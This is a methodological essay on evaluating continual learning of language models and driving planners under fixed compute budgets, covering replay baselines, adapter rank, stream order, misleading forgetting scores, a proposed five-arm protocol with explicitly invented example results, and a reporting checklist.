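In *Beyond Endpoint Scores*, Choi (2026) compared two ways of teaching a language model facts that had changed on Wikidata, a public database. About 200 facts arrived each month for 24 months. One learner trained a LoRA adapter on the full history every month. The other, called a periodic hierarchy, replayed the full history only every six months and used a smaller adapter for the updates in between.

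After month 24, the hierarchy's accuracy on all facts so far was 0.131 higher than monthly replay's. Averaged over all 24 months, its lead was only 0.040, and in month 23 its accuracy was 0.049 lower. The hierarchy replays everything in some months, including month 24, so the final test measures it at its best. Versions with a full replay every 3, 6 or 12 months all finished at about 0.969, but their averages over the stream were 0.943, 0.885 and 0.813.

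The size of the adapter mattered even more. Monthly replay had used rank 8, a common choice that gives the adapter few weights. With rank 72, it beat the hierarchy by 0.093 on average, although the final scores were almost equal. The larger adapter took only 8% more training time, so the original baseline had been limited by its number of weights rather than by compute. On a second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the hierarchy led by 0.050 on average when replay used the smaller adapter, but trailed by 0.116 when replay used the larger one.

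None of these comparisons holds compute equal. The hierarchy trained for 586 seconds, while monthly replay took 2,062 seconds at rank 8 and 2,230 at rank 72. Choi concludes that the hierarchy uses less compute, not that it performs better. A benchmark with a fixed budget would also limit monthly replay to 586 seconds, and these results don't show which method would perform better under that limit.

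Choi recommends naming a method the winner only if it leads at every chosen time, adapter size and question wording. This is strict, since a method would lose the win over one bad month. Someone who runs a service may care more about average performance and the worst month, and a benchmark that tests after every step can report both.

The order of the stream can also change which method scores higher. In *Continual Drive*, one group of scenarios badly damaged one of the two planners. When that group came last, training the whole network finished 0.220 ahead of training small adapters, but averaged over the seven stages it was 0.054 behind. For the two planners, final rankings had correlations of 0.95 and 0.84 between two random seeds, but only 0.41 and −0.03 between the original and reversed orders. If there is compute for only one more run, changing the order is therefore likely to be more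 informative than changing the seed. A stream sorted by date has only one natural order, but its start date can be varied.

### When low forgetting hides a worse model

Forgetting scores measure how much performance on each group of data changes after the model has learned it, so they miss any harm done by the learning itself. Over 12 runs with one of the driving planners, this change averaged −0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero. Yet the final planners scored 0.135 lower than the deployed one, and nearly all of that loss was already present right after each group was learned.

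The accuracy matrix should therefore start with the model's accuracy before any update, as it does in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*. *The Art of Not Forgetting* (2026) starts with a related check of whether the model learns anything at all.

Joint training helps identify the cause of such a loss. When Li, Mao and colleagues updated this planner's whole network one group at a time, its score fell from 0.528 to 0.258. When they shuffled all the groups together and trained on the same number of samples, the score fell only to 0.480. About four fifths of the loss therefore came from training in sequence, and the rest from the new data or the training settings. These are single runs, so the split is approximate.

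### A protocol with five arms

*Foundation vs. Specialized Models* (2025) compares four protocols for training forecasting models: on each dataset in turn, on all datasets so far, on each dataset separately, and on all datasets at once. These protocols specify which data a model uses, but a benchmark for limited compute must also specify how long each model trains.

Nobody has run this example protocol. The stream has 20 steps of 50,000 samples each, and the learner gets 800 iterations per step with a batch size of 250, enough to process 200,000 samples. Coverage at step t is therefore 4/t, which falls from 4 in the first step to 1 in the fourth and 0.2 in the last.

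| Arm | Data available in each step | Iterations per step | Total iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform replay | everything so far | 800 | 16,000 |
| Small buffer | new data and 5,000 old samples | 800 | 16,000 |
| No replay | new data only | 800 | 16,000 |
| Full pass | everything so far | 200 in step 1, rising to 4,000 in step 20 | 42,000 |
| Joint training | all one million samples from the start | no steps | 16,000 |

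All arms start from the same weights and use the same test data, with a separate test set for each step. The learning rate should decay over the iterations each arm runs.

The small-buffer arm needs to train on the same mix of old and new data as uniform replay. At step 20, the last step, uniform replay draws about 190,000 old samples and 10,000 new ones. If the small-buffer arm drew at random from its 5,000 old and 50,000 new samples, only 9% of its training data would be old, and the comparison would measure the effect of the replay ratio as well as that of storage. With the same mix, it replays each stored old sample 38 times in that step, whereas uniform replay draws each old sample 0.2 times on average.

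The full-pass arm is flawed because one pass takes fewer than 800 iterations in each of the first three steps. Giving the arm at least 800 iterations in every step would fix this and raise its total to 43,200.

The five arms together take 106,000 iterations, or 26.5 million samples. Each repetition would cost about $77 at the rate in the 2023 ImageNet experiments, where training a ResNet-50 on 12 million images cost $35.

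### Reading the differences

These are invented results for the five arms. "Old data" is the data from steps 1 to 19, and the first accuracy column shows the average just after each of those steps.

| Arm | Old data, just after its step (%) | Old data, at the end (%) | Data from step 20, at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform replay | 74 | 66 | 62 |
| Small buffer | 73 | 58 | 61 |
| No replay | 83 | 31 | 81 |
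| Full pass | 80 | 76 | 74 |
| Joint training | – | 71 | 71 |

Uniform replay, which stores everything, scores 8 points higher on old data here than the small buffer does. If the two had scored the same, extra storage would be useless at this budget, and a benchmark could limit the buffer without changing the results much. Compared with no replay, uniform replay scores 35 points higher on old data and 19 points lower on the newest.

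The full pass beats uniform replay by 10 points on old data. This gap has two parts:

gap at the end = gap just after learning + difference in forgetting

Just after learning, the full pass leads uniform replay by 80 − 74 = 6 points. Forgetting then lowers uniform replay by 8 points and the full pass by 4, which widens the gap to 10. So 6 of the 10 points come from undertraining and 4 from additional forgetting under limited coverage. In a class-incremental stream, the test also gets harder as classes accumulate, but this affects both arms and largely cancels out.

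The split is imperfect because a model trained with uniform replay can keep learning a sample long after the step in which it arrived, which offsets some of the forgetting. A plot of accuracy on each step's data over time would show this later learning as a rise before the decline.

Data from the last step provides a simpler test, because no later training could have made the model forget it. The 12-point gap between the full pass and uniform replay on this data is therefore due to undertraining. Uniform replay never draws about 82% of those samples.

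Joint training and uniform replay use the same total compute, so the 5-point gap between them on old data comes from receiving the data in portions. Forgetting is only part of that gap, because the two methods also draw samples at different rates. Joint training uses every sample four times, while uniform replay draws a sample from step 1 about 14 times, one from step 10 about three times and one from step 20 only 0.2 times on average. If uniform replay did worse than joint training on data from step 1, too few draws could not be the reason, and forgetting would be the most likely explanation.

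Joint training isn't an upper limit either. In this example, the full pass beats joint training by 5 points because it trains for 2.6 times as long. Qiu largely avoided this problem by training the joint model for 208 steps, nearly as long as the longest continual run.

A new method can join as a sixth arm, but any extra computation it needs per iteration reduces the number of iterations it gets. Distillation would get 600 iterations per step, and a method that scores three candidates for every sample it uses would get 400.

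### Varying the budget

Testing a single budget can't show that compute caused a result. Running uniform replay with 200, 800 and 4,000 iterations per step would give a final coverage of 0.05, 0.2 and 1. Each run should be compared with a joint training run that uses the same total number of iterations, which would be 4,000, 16,000 and 80,000. If the gap between replay and joint training closes as coverage rises, the compute limit was probably responsible. If the gap stays the same, the cause is more likely something else, such as the learning rate or the uneven use of old and new data.

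A joint run of 42,000 iterations would also help interpret the full pass. If it scored 77% on old data instead of 71%, longer training alone would account for about 6 points of the full pass's 10-point lead, and only about 4 would need another explanation.

A benchmark should also test the baseline with extra compute, in case it is merely undertrained at the fixed budget. Thede and colleagues did this when adapting a model to German. They trained ordinary replay until it stopped improving, which took up to 2.27 times the original budget. It learned German better, but it still didn't consistently balance learning and forgetting better than their own method did with the original budget.

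Coverage depends on how finely the benchmark divides the stream. With 50 steps of 20,000 samples and 320 iterations each, the total training is the same, but coverage in the last step is 0.08 instead of 0.2. The learner still draws a given sample from the middle of the stream about three times by the end. A benchmark should therefore report draws per sample as well as coverage, or splitting the stream into more steps will look like a much tighter budget.

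### What to report

Some apparent forgetting can come from how training moves from one step to the next. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) recommends stating whether each new step keeps or resets the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, any averaged copy of the weights and the network's normalisation statistics.

In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues kept one group of scenarios out of training to see how the updates affected other abilities. With replay, one planner forgot little of the groups it replayed, but its average distance from the recorded path on the held-out group rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres. More than half of the rise came in the first stage, when the planner also switched from averaged weights to ordinary ones, which may have caused some of the rise.

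A paper that uses a fixed iteration budget should report at least the following:

- iterations per step, batch size and FLOPs per iteration, with the number of forward and backward passes charged to each method
- samples stored, coverage and the share of new data at every step, and how often the learner draws samples of different ages
- total storage in bytes, including old models and stored outputs
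- the number of tuning runs per method, the data used for tuning, and any pretraining outside the budget
- the full accuracy matrix, starting with the model before its first update, along with the final, average and worst scores
- results for each seed and each order separately
- what carries over between steps, including the learning-rate schedule
- the compute needed for each prediction, if methods differ in it
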